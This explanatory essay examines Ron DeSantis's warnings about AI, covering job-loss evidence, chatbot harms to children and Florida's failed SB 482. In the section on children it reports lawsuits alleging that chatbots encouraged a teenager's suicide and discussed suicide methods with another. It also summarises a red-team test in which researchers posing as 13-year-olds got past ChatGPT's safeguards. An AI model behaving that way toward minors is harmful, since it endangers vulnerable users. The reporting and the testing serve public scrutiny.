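# Ron DeSantis's warnings about AI's effects on jobs, human dignity and children

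## What has DeSantis warned about, and when?

Ron DeSantis has been the Republican governor of Florida since 2019, and term limits require him to leave office in January 2027. Since mid-2025 he has warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could put people out of work, harm children and take over things that humans ought to do for themselves. He has also asked Florida's legislature to pass laws against some of these dangers.

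DeSantis's views on AI put him at odds with President Donald Trump, the leader of his party, who has sided with the technology industry and wants to keep the states from regulating AI. Turner (2026) reported in *Trump says he's the only 'guardrail' needed for AI data centers* on 18 September 2026 that DeSantis continued to ask for controls after Trump posted online that he was the only "guardrail" needed.

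Atterbury and Leonard (2026), in *Florida is now OpenAI's biggest problem in red America*, judged that Florida, led by DeSantis and the state attorney general, James Uthmeier, was pushing harder for AI regulation than any other Republican state. Uthmeier had just sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. But DeSantis's main AI bill failed when the Florida House declined to hear it and sided with the White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*.

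He may also want to be president. He sought the Republican nomination in 2024, and after he spoke in Dallas in September 2025, one dinner guest told The Washington Times (2025) that he looked to be running again. When an interviewer asked him in May 2026 whether he would run, he answered "Who knows?" He had still not disclosed his plans on 3 November, when *DeSantis calls out issues with GOP as 2028 looms in distance* (Carter, 2026) reported on the problems he saw ahead for Republicans. Ambition gives a politician a reason to take up a worry that voters already have, which is relevant to judging his sincerity but not to whether people will lose their jobs to AI.

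### The "enhance or supplant" test

DeSantis judges a technology by whether it improves human life or replaces human beings. In Jacksonville on 7 July 2025, he contrasted technology that serves "to enhance the human experience" with technology that would "supplant" it (Turner, 2025, *Taking Issue with 'Tech Overlords'*). This appears to be his earliest use of the test. According to Florida Politics, he was discussing debate programs at the time and said it was important to "prevent AI from taking over everything."

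A week earlier, on 30 June, DeSantis had vetoed HB 827, a bill that would have had the state Department of Commerce study job losses and gains from automation and AI. The legislature had passed it with one dissenting vote. In his veto letter, DeSantis argued that AI was changing so fast that the study would "likely be obsolete by the time it was actually published." The bill's sponsor, Democrat Leonard Spencer, replied that it regulated nothing and would only have helped the state understand how AI was affecting its labor market. The veto left DeSantis without state figures that might have been used to test his warning about AI.

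By September DeSantis had turned the contrast into a test of which technologies he would accept. "I welcome technologies that will enhance the human experience," he told the State Freedom Caucus Network's summit in Dallas on 5 September, but he said he did not welcome things that would supplant it. He promised legal protections for individuals and said he did not want to be "governed by a handful of oligarchs in Silicon Valley." NTD's *DeSantis Announces 'Individual Bill of Rights' to Protect Floridians From AI* (2025) gives the fullest account of the speech. DeSantis seems to have repeated the test in Hershey, Pennsylvania, that October, though the evidence for that speech is weak.

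The test applies to how a technology is used, so the same program can pass in one case and fail in another. An accountant who has AI check a ledger for errors gets more done. If her firm then has the AI do the ledger and stops hiring graduates, the software has taken their place. DeSantis has given no rule for the cases in between, such as a firm that lays off no accountants but replaces fewer of those who retire. He and his family have used AI themselves. In Ocala in November 2025, he talked about his wife and children making songs with it, and about using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to find a football game. *DeSantis Cautions Against Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Jobs* (Costeines, 2025) reported both stories, along with DeSantis's worry that people would soon be unable to tell what was real.

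The test also leaves out any weighing of gains against losses. In October 2026, DeSantis attacked Altman for saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for the benefits of AI (Turner 2026, *DeSantis blasts Sam Altman for saying world should accept 'some bad things'*). Altman's remark implies that the benefits can justify some harm. On a strict reading of DeSantis's test, a technology that replaces people fails however large the gain. DeSantis has never said whether he means it that strictly, and a state that wants factories and rocket launches could hardly apply it that way.

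### How the warnings follow from the test

The warning about jobs follows most directly from this idea, since a machine that does a worker's job has literally supplanted the worker. DeSantis applies the idea mainly to white-collar (office and professional) work, rather than manual work or the skilled trades.

DeSantis has also warned about AI replacing human judgment, which he treats as a matter of human dignity. In Panama City Beach on 28 July 2025, he objected to the idea that people no longer need to think for themselves, and added that AI is often wrong. In his January 2026 State of the State address, he said Floridians could never give up the responsibility to think for themselves as "human beings that are made in the image of God" (Saunders, 2026, *Gov. DeSantis touts accomplishments in his final State of the State address*).

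The link is less direct for children. A companion chatbot, an AI program built to hold personal, continuing conversations, can take the place of a friend or a parent. Tim Estes, whom FOX 35 Orlando's *Governor DeSantis renews warning of A.I. accessibility* describes as an AI pioneer, put this most clearly when he told parents at a roundtable at New College of Florida in early 2026 that such software is designed to "replace you as the parent." DeSantis's own remedy was to require a parent's consent for minors to use chatbots, as Cancel (2026) reported in *DeSantis Amplifies Warning on 'Real Perils' of AI, Data Centers*. He has also asked for protection, above all for young people, against deepfakes, AI-made images, videos or recordings that show a real person doing or saying what they did not. Deepfakes loosely fit the test because they substitute a fabricated person for the real one, but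 they fit better with his warning of "an age of darkness and deceit," which WUSF's *DeSantis proposes Florida AI bill of rights to address 'obvious dangers'* (2025) reported from The Villages.

Some of his complaints have little to do with the test. In late July 2025 he predicted that people would use AI "to scam, to cheat, to steal, to harm people," in remarks that Gollon (2025) collected. Those harms would be as bad even if AI replaced nobody. His proposals on data centers, which house the computers that run AI, are about who pays for them and whether a town can refuse one. The test explains why he groups jobs, dignity and children together, but it doesn't explain his whole AI policy.

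### What kind of evidence the record is

DeSantis has made most of his remarks about AI aloud, and reporters then quoted only a sentence or two, so the best evidence is sources that preserve the whole remark. His announcement in The Villages is covered by a press release, the Florida Governor's Office's *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (2025), and by a full recording with FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis proposes 'Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights'*. FOX 13 News' *Florida Gov. Ron DeSantis last State of the State* (2026) includes a recording of the January 2026 address. The longest passage on jobs is in the transcript of the Milken Institute's *Building a Future-Ready Workforce* (2026), which carries a warning that it may contain errors.

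Fewer press reports are independent than a search suggests, because the News Service of Florida supplies stories to outlets across the state. Creative Loafing Tampa's *DeSantis blasts Sam Altman for saying world should accept 'some bad things'* (2026), for example, also ran in Orlando Weekly a day later, so the two count as one source.

The weakest sources are the pages of Citizen Portal, a website on which an AI system summarizes videos of public meetings. The only account of the Hershey speech is Citizen Portal's *DeSantis warns of big-tech control over AI* (2025), which carries a notice that AI makes mistakes and that readers should check the video. Blake (2025), in *DeSantis Reflects On Gubernatorial Record, Hails Conservative Leadership at Buckley Conference*, confirms that DeSantis spoke in New Haven, Connecticut, on 14 November 2025, but the account of what he said there about AI comes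 from another machine summary. Such pages can help readers find a relevant speech, but they are not a sound basis for quoting him.

On two occasions, DeSantis attributed forecasts of job loss to other people, then added his own views. In Ocala, he introduced the loss of white-collar jobs with "A lot of people are saying." He said he did not think this was a good thing and concluded that government should not subsidize AI. At the Milken Institute's conference in May 2026, he again described the most extreme forecast as something "some people say." He then made a narrower prediction of his own, that people in automatable white-collar jobs would be "more at risk" than someone who comes to fix the pipes. This prediction only compares two groups, so it could prove true even if few office workers lost their jobs. A headline saying DeSantis predicted mass unemployment would confuse his prediction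 with the forecast he attributed to others.

### Chronology

Where an entry says "reported," the date is that of the news story, and the remark may be slightly older.

- 30 June 2025: He vetoes HB 827, the bill for a state study of AI and jobs.
- 7 July 2025, Jacksonville: He contrasts enhancing the human experience with supplanting it, and promises "a coherent approach" to AI.
- 28 and 29 July 2025, Panama City Beach and Orlando: He says that Florida will have an AI policy within months and that it may need legislation.
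- 5 September 2025, Dallas: He promises an AI bill of rights for individuals.
- October 2025, Hershey, Pennsylvania: He repeats the test, if the summary that Citizen Portal posted on 12 October is right.
- 14 November 2025, New Haven: He addresses the Buckley Institute, apparently with a passage on the power of large AI companies.
- Week of 17 November 2025, Ocala: He passes on predictions about white-collar jobs and opposes subsidies for AI.
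- 4 December 2025, The Villages: He proposes Florida's AI Bill of Rights, a package of rules on AI, together with limits on data centers.
- 15 December 2025 (probable date), Jupiter: He defends Florida's right to regulate AI.
- 13 January 2026, Tallahassee: He tells legislators that AI development must be "moral and ethical."
- Early February 2026 (probably the 4th), New College of Florida: He renews his call for state rules.
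- 4 May 2026, Los Angeles: He compares the risks to office workers and plumbers at the Milken Institute's conference.
- 11 June 2026: He attacks a reported White House effort to block state AI laws.
- 18 September 2026 (reported): He keeps to his demand for controls after Trump's "guardrail" post.
- 12 October 2026 (reported): He criticizes Altman over "some bad things happening."
- 3 November 2026 (reported): He describes the problems facing his party, in an interview round-up that the Washington Examiner files under "big tech" among other subjects.

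### The dispute with Washington

Several of these remarks concern federal preemption, a national rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. In 2025 the US House passed a budget bill that would have kept states from regulating AI for ten years. DeSantis criticized the idea in June, and the Senate removed it. Trump revived it in December 2025 with an executive order against state AI laws, which *Mind the Gap*, a University of Miami law review article, cites as "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence." State senator Tom Leek still filed DeSantis's proposal as SB 482 on 22 December, according to Jax Today's *AI 'Bill of Rights' proposed in Florida Senate* (2025). Supporters of a national rule fear a patchwork of fifty different state laws, and some Republicans worry about what California will impose. DeSantis has replied that he dislikes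 California's ideas too, but "that's not a reason to take away Florida's rights," as Orlando Weekly reported. In June 2026 he said in the Washington Examiner that preemption without a broader set of rules would be an "amnesty for Big Tech," which leaves room for a federal law that includes such rules. The dispute is about who should regulate AI, and its outcome won't show whether his warnings are true. The number of office jobs AI eliminates, for example, depends on what the technology can do and what employers do with it. Someone who believed all his warnings could still want Congress to act, so that children in Georgia and Florida had the same protection, and someone who thought them exaggerated could still hold that Florida is free to pass its own laws.

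## What does he say AI will do to jobs, and what does the evidence show?

DeSantis's earliest known claim about AI and jobs was about the present. Gollon reported that in late July 2025 DeSantis described graduates who go into entry-level "grunt work" and said that AI "is replacing some of those jobs." He was speaking for himself, and the claim is modest, since "some" could mean a few thousand jobs.

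In Ocala that November, he repeated other people's forecasts about white-collar jobs. According to Costeines, his example was accounting, a career that students go to college expecting to enter. He gave his strongest warning in his January 2026 State of the State address, telling legislators that AI could leave many Americans out of work, though he presented this only as a possibility.

The following month he said that data centers employ few people, countering the promise that they bring jobs to the towns that accept them. He is broadly right. Building a large center can take more than a thousand workers for a year or two, but running it takes a much smaller staff of technicians and guards.

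In May 2026 he compared office workers with plumbers at the Milken Institute. In a post on X that month, he also complained that large technology firms warn of AI replacing workers while they continue to support H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreign employees (The American Bazaar, 2026). He wrote that it was "not hard to see why people view Big Tech unfavorably."

After Republicans lost both houses of Congress in November, DeSantis said their campaigns had focused more on transgender issues than on employment, the economy and AI, according to EconoTimes' *DeSantis Says GOP Campaigns Missed Voters' Economic and AI Concerns* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. That is a claim about what worries voters, who may fear losing their jobs to AI whether or not it is taking them. He doesn't say in any of these remarks how many jobs will be lost or by when, so they are hard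 to prove wrong.

### From the industry's forecasts to vocational training

DeSantis's separate remarks about jobs form a single argument. He starts from predictions by the industry and others, concludes that government should not help pay for the technology, and offers vocational training to people who need another way to earn a living.

The best-known forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported that he was still giving a five-year horizon eighteen months later. DeSantis's post about visas responded to discussion of comments by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division.

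These forecasters know the technology well, but they also sell it, and firms would pay a lot for a product that can do the work of half their junior staff. DeSantis's post on visas raises a problem for his own argument. He seems to see the companies' demand for foreign staff as cynical, and it does look that way if they believe their own predictions. But if they don't believe them, he has less reason to rely on those predictions. The companies may want experienced engineers while expecting to need fewer beginners, which would be consistent. But many H-1B workers are recent graduates of American universities, so this explains only part of the demand.

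In Ocala, DeSantis asked why government would subsidize something that could "cause problems for folks." When he announced his AI proposals on 4 December 2025, he scorned people who want to "give Big Tech whatever they want, subsidize it," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Florida's DeSantis Proposes New AI Safeguards on Privacy, Minors* (2025).

Refusing to subsidize data centers makes sense as a use of public money, because a state that pays for one gets few permanent jobs and may be helping to pay for software that eliminates others. But the refusal does very little to protect workers, since state subsidies mostly affect where companies put their data centers. An accounting firm in Ocala can use AI that runs on computers in Virginia, so Florida's refusal to help pay for a data center doesn't make the firm's junior staff any safer.

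On training, DeSantis said at the Milken Institute that Florida had doubled its apprenticeships and that students could leave high school with a certification in welding or in heating and air conditioning. Some students on the Space Coast qualify as aviation mechanics and go to work for SpaceX. He wants the rest of the country to do the same. He also blamed social stigma for pushing students into degrees that left some in debt, and said he did not think it was bad that fewer men were going to college.

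DeSantis said these policies began as a way to attract manufacturers, who already needed skilled labor before AI took off. So Florida did not design them for people displaced by AI. In the Milken Institute transcript, the interviewer, Charles Gasparino, called vocational schools "AI-proof", while DeSantis said only that plumbers were safer than office workers.

That comparison also depends on the kind of manual work. Florida has expanded training for commercial truck licenses, but companies are trying hard to automate driving. Plumbing is much harder to automate because plumbers work in a different cramped space every day.

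A certificate earned in high school also does more for a 17-year-old choosing a career than for a 45-year-old accountant with a mortgage, who would have to start again on an apprentice's pay. And if many office workers did move into the trades, they would compete with the people already there for customers who might themselves have lost office jobs. DeSantis would presumably answer that Florida's population is growing and needs more electricians anyway. That argument works for a few thousand newcomers but hardly for several hundred thousand.

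### Do his proposals protect anyone's job?

Florida's AI Bill of Rights contains almost nothing about employment. The summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) includes a ban on government agencies using Chinese AI tools and a rule against using a person's name, image or likeness without consent. The likeness rule could help an actor or model whom an advertiser would otherwise replace with an AI copy. In his press release, DeSantis also proposed barring AI from providing licensed therapy and insurers from relying on AI alone to decide claims. Those rules would keep some counselors and claims adjusters in work, although their purpose is to protect patients and policyholders.

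None of this would stop the accounting firm from replacing its junior staff, or require it to give them notice or retrain them. DeSantis has also rejected a life on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone whether or not they work. His policy therefore offers little to workers whom AI has already displaced, apart from the training that Florida offers anyway.

Other politicians have gone further. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would tax large technology companies to fund job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs. Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters union, gave a statement supporting the bill (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). On the right, Senator Josh Hawley has also warned about AI's effects on workers, and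 Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, told his podcast audience that companies would "toss you aside like trash" once they had robots. Fortune (2025) contrasted Bannon's warning with a prediction by Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, that AI would make productive workers "a heck of a lot of money."

### What the labor market data show

The strongest evidence for DeSantis's warning comes from economists at Stanford University. They found that employment fell 16% among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, Fortune (2026) reported in May. An occupation's exposure is how much of its work AI could do or assist with. Software developers and customer service workers have high exposure, while home health aides have low exposure.

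The Stanford team, led by Erik Brynjolfsson, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. The records show how many people of each age a firm employs in each occupation every month. The team compared employment from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, among young workers in the occupations most and least exposed to AI. They also adjusted for changes that affected a whole firm, so if a company had a bad year and cut staff everywhere, the cuts would not count as an effect of AI.

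The 16% is therefore a relative figure. Suppose the number of young workers in the least exposed jobs rose by 5% while the number in the most exposed jobs fell by 12%. The second group would be about 16% smaller than if it had also grown by 5%. The number of older workers in the exposed occupations did not fall comparably, which suggests firms were hiring fewer beginners and keeping their experienced staff.

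This fits what DeSantis said about graduates and grunt work in July 2025, a month before the Stanford team first published its results. It fits his later warnings less well, because those were about white-collar workers in general, and experienced ones had mostly kept their jobs.

The study does not prove that AI caused the fall. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back at about the time ChatGPT appeared. The study adjusts for firm-wide changes, which deals with part of this problem, but employers short of money may still have cut junior programmers before other junior staff for reasons unrelated to AI.

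The Budget Lab at Yale University, which tracks the whole labor market each month, has found no clear break since ChatGPT's release. Its researchers use the government's household survey to measure how quickly the mix of occupations is changing, and they compare that pace with the pace when computers and the internet spread. They also check whether people in occupations highly exposed to AI are doing worse. Fortune quoted their conclusion that these measures "remain flat, lie within historical ranges, or continue along the trends" of earlier years. The unemployment rate was 4.3% in March 2026, about the same as before the pandemic.

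Both findings can be true because the group the Stanford team studied is small. About 12.5 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs. If a fifth of them work in the most exposed occupations, that is 2.5 million people, and a 16% decline would be 400,000 jobs. That is about a quarter of one percent of total US employment, which is around 163 million. A loss of that size would be hard to distinguish from ordinary monthly movement in a national survey, and the survey Yale uses includes relatively few people of that age in those occupations.

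Unemployment figures can also miss the change, because a firm that stops recruiting lays nobody off. The graduate it would have hired may take a restaurant job or go back to university, and the government doesn't count that person as unemployed in either case. *As AI adoption accelerates, new grads are getting left in the lurch* (Stockbridge, 2026) describes the job search of Anthony Zarczynski, who graduated in digital media from the University of Central Florida in spring 2026. It reports that businesses were increasingly replacing entry-level jobs with AI tools, and that Florida's candidates for the US Senate were finding the trend hard to ignore. One graduate's search can't show why employers are not hiring, but it illustrates the kind of difficulty that a 4.3% unemployment rate can conceal.

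Employers cite AI as a reason for only a small share of the job cuts they announce. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted more than 50,000 such cuts in 2025, and 71,825 since 2023, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. American employers announced about 1.2 million cuts in total in 2025, so AI accounted for less than one in twenty. The count may be too high, because companies may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway because of poor sales, but it also leaves out jobs that firms did not fill.

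In August, *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) described a survey in which more than 90% of executives said AI had had no impact on employment. Almost as many saw no effect on productivity. These answers are hard to reconcile with AI replacing workers on a large scale, though executives may not notice when a department hires three graduates instead of its usual five. In October, *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions* (Hallas, 2026) reported that experts thought the job market had turned out far better than forecast, even in industries they considered sensitive to AI.

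### What the largest forecasts would mean

The forecasts that frighten people are many times larger than anything in these data. One appears in *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), a report by the Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff that Senator Bernie Sanders commissioned. His staff asked ChatGPT to analyze federal job descriptions from across the economy and predict which tasks AI and automation could perform. According to ChatGPT's analysis, AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs over ten years, including those of 64% of accountants and 47% of truck drivers.

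Half of all US employment would be about 82 million jobs, so this estimate is well over half. Spread evenly, it means losing 10 million jobs a year. The United States lost about 8.7 million jobs from peak to trough in the slump that began in 2008. Those yearly losses would raise unemployment from 4.3% to about 10% in the first year, assuming a labor force of roughly 170 million and no new jobs to replace the lost ones.

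Job losses on that scale had not happened by March 2026, five months after Sanders's staff published the figure. That doesn't refute a ten-year forecast, because the losses could come late. The bigger weakness is that the estimate measures only exposure, based on ChatGPT's judgment of which tasks machines could do. It does not account for what the machines would cost, whether customers would accept them, or what new work people would find. The International Monetary Fund estimates that more than 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, but that figure needs the same caution, because AI would make workers more productive in many of those jobs.

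Amodei's "half" is different again because it covers only entry-level office jobs. If one American job in ten fits that description, half of them would be about 8 million. Losing them would be a disaster for young people, but half the workforce would be ten times as many. DeSantis's own statements do not depend on any of these numbers, since "many Americans out of work" could describe 8 million people or 800,000.

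### Economists' objections

Kathryn Anne Edwards, a labor economist, thinks it may be impossible to measure technology's effect on jobs precisely. She told the technology newsletter Platformer that it is very hard to see technology adding or removing workers while it happens, and that "even after the fact it's very hard to attribute job loss to technology." Firms take a long time to adjust to a new tool. Some people will lose their jobs, and others will change jobs or find that their job has changed.

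Edwards's objection counts against DeSantis's claim that AI is already replacing graduates, the sort of statement she thinks nobody can easily verify. It counts equally against confident reassurance, because if job losses from technology are hard to see, flat national figures are weak evidence that there are none. The best reply to her is to look where an effect should appear first and to compare similar workers with different exposure to AI, as the Stanford team did. Better data would also help, such as from the state study DeSantis vetoed in June 2025. A government can also help people without settling the question, because unemployment pay and retraining work the same way whether a worker lost her job to software or to a recession.

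Another objection is that economies create work as well as destroy it. The experts in Hallas's report trust the American "entrepreneurial spirit," and history mostly supports them. Farming once employed most Americans and now employs fewer than one in fifty, but this didn't cause mass unemployment because people moved into new kinds of jobs. A forecast that only subtracts the tasks AI can do from today's jobs leaves out any new ones.

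The best reply is that the move off the farms took more than a century, so much of it happened as children chose different work from their parents. If AI can learn a new office task within months of someone inventing it, some of the new jobs may go to machines as well. Even a successful transition can be hard on people who start their careers during it. Junior accountants learn to judge a company's books by first doing the dull work of checking them. A firm that gives this work to AI saves money now but may have trouble finding senior accountants in ten years.

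## What harms to children does he describe, and what has Florida done about them?

DeSantis asked the legislature for detailed rules to protect children from AI, though he has offered workers little except training. His main worry is chatbots that befriend minors and may encourage them to harm themselves. He has also warned about sexual deepfakes of children and software that poses as a therapist, and he wants parents to be able to see what their children tell chatbots.

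His language grew harsher as the legislature resisted him. WUSF reported that he spoke in The Villages on 4 December 2025 of guardrails to ensure that AI "isn't hurting our kids." On 28 April 2026, an hour before a special session began, he released a 30-second video about AI "grooming and sexually exploiting children" and "chatbots coaching kids to suicide." The video called the billionaires responsible "the new digital Epsteins," after the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to the Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom*. The evidence is much stronger for some of these harms than for others.

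### Sexual deepfakes and AI therapists

Sexual deepfakes are the easiest of these harms to establish, because making and sharing the image is itself harmful. Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 and reported in March 2025 that one in eight knew someone who had been targeted with a fake nude image, and one in seventeen had been targeted themselves.

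In June 2025 DeSantis signed Brooke's Law, which gives online platforms 48 hours to take down a sexual deepfake once the victim asks. His December press release proposed to "reenact" protections that Florida already had. SB 482, the bill that followed, lists a right to protection from such images but states that the list creates no new rights, so it would have changed almost nothing for a girl whose classmates share a fake nude of her.

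DeSantis has proposed banning AI therapy, and some young people do ask chatbots for this kind of help. Ryan McBain of the research organization RAND and colleagues surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 in early 2025, and 13% said they had used AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Over 90% of those users found the advice helpful, though that doesn't mean it was good advice.

The ban did not make it into SB 482. Yet when the Senate passed the bill, Senate President Ben Albritton used therapy as his example, calling counseling "a job people do for people" in The Capitolist's *Florida Senate passes AI Bill of Rights*. The bill would still have let a chatbot counsel a teenager whose parent had consented to the account, as long as she saw a notice that it was not human.

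### The death of Sewell Setzer

Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, spoke beside DeSantis in The Villages. She said it was too late for her son but "not too late to protect millions of other children in our state."

Garcia gave her account in a lawsuit she filed in federal court in Orlando in October 2024. Sewell began using Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters, in April 2023. He became attached to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*, and some of their exchanges were sexual. He withdrew from friends and did worse at school. His parents took him to a therapist, but they did not know what he was telling the chatbot, including that he had thoughts of suicide. In their last exchange, he wrote about coming home to the character, and the chatbot urged him to do so. He died moments later.

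"Coaching" describes this case poorly. The chatbot had earlier told him not to hurt himself, and "come home" is not an instruction to die. The messages are much stronger evidence for a different complaint, that a company let a child form a sexualized attachment to its product and alerted no adult when he talked about suicide. DeSantis's word better fits what the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, alleged when they sued OpenAI in August 2025. They said ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with their son and offered to help with a note. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help.

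In January 2026, Garcia agreed with Character.AI and Google to settle her lawsuit against them, so no jury will decide what part the chatbot played in Sewell's death.

### What research shows about minors and chatbots

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises parents about technology, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. It found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. A third had discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person. These figures look high partly because they include teenagers who used general programs such as ChatGPT as companions.

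When the Pew Research Center asked 1,458 teenagers about particular products that autumn, 59% said they used ChatGPT and only 9% said they used Character.AI. Twelve percent said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, which is much lower than 72% but would still be about 2.5 million American teenagers. Pew also found some support for DeSantis's worry about what parents can see. About 64% of teenagers said they used chatbots, while only 51% of parents said their teenager did.

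McBain and colleagues also tested how chatbots answer questions about suicide. They wrote 30 questions, had 13 clinicians rate how risky it would be to answer each one directly, and put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the three directly answered the questions with the highest risk rating. But they did not reliably distinguish between intermediate risk levels, and sometimes answered questions that the clinicians considered risky.

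The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, got worse results from ChatGPT in August 2025. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and judged 53% of 1,200 responses harmful. The test shows that a determined 13-year-old could get around the safeguards, but it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT gives children harmful responses, because the researchers chose prompts likely to cause trouble.

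Both tests relied mainly on short exchanges, but Sewell talked with his chatbot for months. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so single-question tests may miss the most dangerous cases. The companies have since replaced the models used in both tests.

None of this shows how often chatbots cause self-harm. In 2023, about 20% of American high school students told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. If 72% of students have tried an AI companion and the two are unrelated, about 14% of students would be in both groups. That is more than two million people, so some cases of self-harm would follow chatbot use by coincidence.

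A trial can provide better evidence, but the main one did not include children. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. The evidence is enough to justify precautions for children, but not to conclude that chatbots have increased the number of suicides.

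Companies had begun to take precautions before DeSantis announced his proposal. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents set hours of use and alert them if ChatGPT detects signs of acute distress. Character.AI ended open-ended conversations for users under 18 by 25 November, nine days before the event in The Villages. Meta followed in January 2026, suspending teenagers' access to its AI characters. These changes are voluntary, so a company can undo them if it starts losing young customers to a rival.

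### How the bill would have worked for a family

Under the Florida Senate's *SB 482* (2026), as Leek filed it, a companion chatbot company must refuse a 15-year-old an account unless a parent consents. A parent who consents can get copies of every conversation, limit the minutes per day and choose the days and hours of use. The company must promptly notify the parent if the child expresses a desire or intent to harm themselves or someone else. At the start of each conversation, and at least once an hour after that, a notice must remind the child to take a break and state that the chatbot is not human.

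If the company knowingly or recklessly breaks these rules, the state can collect up to $50,000 per violation, and the girl can recover up to $10,000 in damages. The bill allows minors to use companion chatbots with a parent's consent, though the Miami Herald described it as a ban.

The bill's alert is narrower than the one DeSantis proposed. In his press release, he promised notice of "concerning behavior," which could include a girl's plan to meet an adult stranger. The bill's alert covers only a child's harm to herself or others. The bill also requires companies to take reasonable measures against "material harmful to minors," but Florida law defines that phrase in sexual terms. The bill therefore has no direct rule against a chatbot encouraging suicide and depends on the alert reaching a parent in time.

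That might have been enough in Sewell's case. Character.AI accepted users his age, and he told the chatbot what he was thinking. Under this law, either he would have had no account or his parents would have known about it and received a warning.

But the bill does not say how a company should find out a user's age. If a company already treats an account as a minor's when it targets content or advertising, it must close the account if there is no consent. A child who enters a false birth year may still escape notice, and the company is liable only if it was at least reckless. Another bill from the same session, the Florida Senate's *SB 1344* (2026), would have gone further by requiring accounts and age checks. To identify children, a company has to check adults too, usually with an identity document or a face scan. Many adults would dislike giving either to a company that also stores their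 private conversations.

Teenagers also have a privacy interest, but SB 482 gives a parent the same right to read a 17-year-old's messages as a 9-year-old's. A boy who asks a chatbot whether he is gay, or what to do about a violent father, may have good reason to keep the conversation from his father. OpenAI's controls send an alert without handing over the conversation. This protects more of the teenager's privacy but relies on software to detect danger that a parent reading the messages might notice earlier. A law could instead require alerts for all minors and give parents full transcripts only for younger children.

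The main legal objection is based on free speech. The law review article *Mind the Gap* lists compelled speech among the unresolved questions, because the state would require companies to display a message. MultiState's *Inside Florida's "AI Bill of Rights"* cites a Colorado law that a federal judge blocked as a likely violation of the First Amendment. Florida's notice is easier to defend than many warnings because it states a plain fact, and courts usually give states more room to require businesses to disclose facts.

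The consent rule is harder to defend, because minors also have a right to receive speech. Two technology industry groups are already challenging a Florida social media law that also has a parental consent rule, arguing that it violates the First Amendment, Jax Today reported. The law, which DeSantis signed in 2024, bars children under 14 from having accounts on certain platforms and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. A federal judge blocked it in June 2025, but an appeals court let Florida enforce it that November while the case continued. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. The judge in Garcia's case declined to rule that it did when she let most of the lawsuit go forward in May 2025.

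### What the Senate changed and why the House refused

Senators rewrote parts of the bill in February 2026. The Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482* (2026) counts a program as a companion chatbot only if it remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a personalized dialogue. A company could argue that a general assistant falls outside the definition because it doesn't ask about feelings unless the user raises them. That would matter a great deal if Pew is right that six times as many teenagers use ChatGPT as Character.AI.

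The new version also let the attorney general's department give a company 45 days to fix a violation before facing a lawsuit, unless the company had willfully or knowingly disregarded the user's age. Schools would have to notify parents before giving students AI teaching tools and let them opt out. By April the bill also barred children from using such tools before sixth grade. WLRN's *Florida’s ‘AI Bill of Rights’* (2026) listed exceptions for supervised use, translation for pupils learning English and help for those with disabilities.

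Two Senate committees approved the bill 10–0 and 18–0, and the full Senate passed it 35–2 on 4 March, according to Russon (2026), in *Senate passes AI Bill of Rights as lawmakers debate parental opt-out*. The House never took it up, and it died on 13 March.

DeSantis then added AI to a special session he had called to redraw congressional districts. On 28 April the Senate passed a new version, SB 2-D, by 37–1. No House member had filed a matching bill. The speaker, Daniel Perez, a Miami Republican who was feuding with DeSantis, said the House would not consider the subject. DeSantis accused House Republicans of siding with the "Big Tech cartel."

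Perez did not dispute the danger to children, and said DeSantis "is not wrong for wanting" to protect them, according to WGCU's *House again rejects DeSantis’ artificial intelligence, vaccine measures* (2026). He opposed the bill because Trump wanted Washington to set the rules. WLRN reported that the Trump administration had also contacted Perez to discourage the bill. The House never voted on it, so nobody knows how many members agreed with him.

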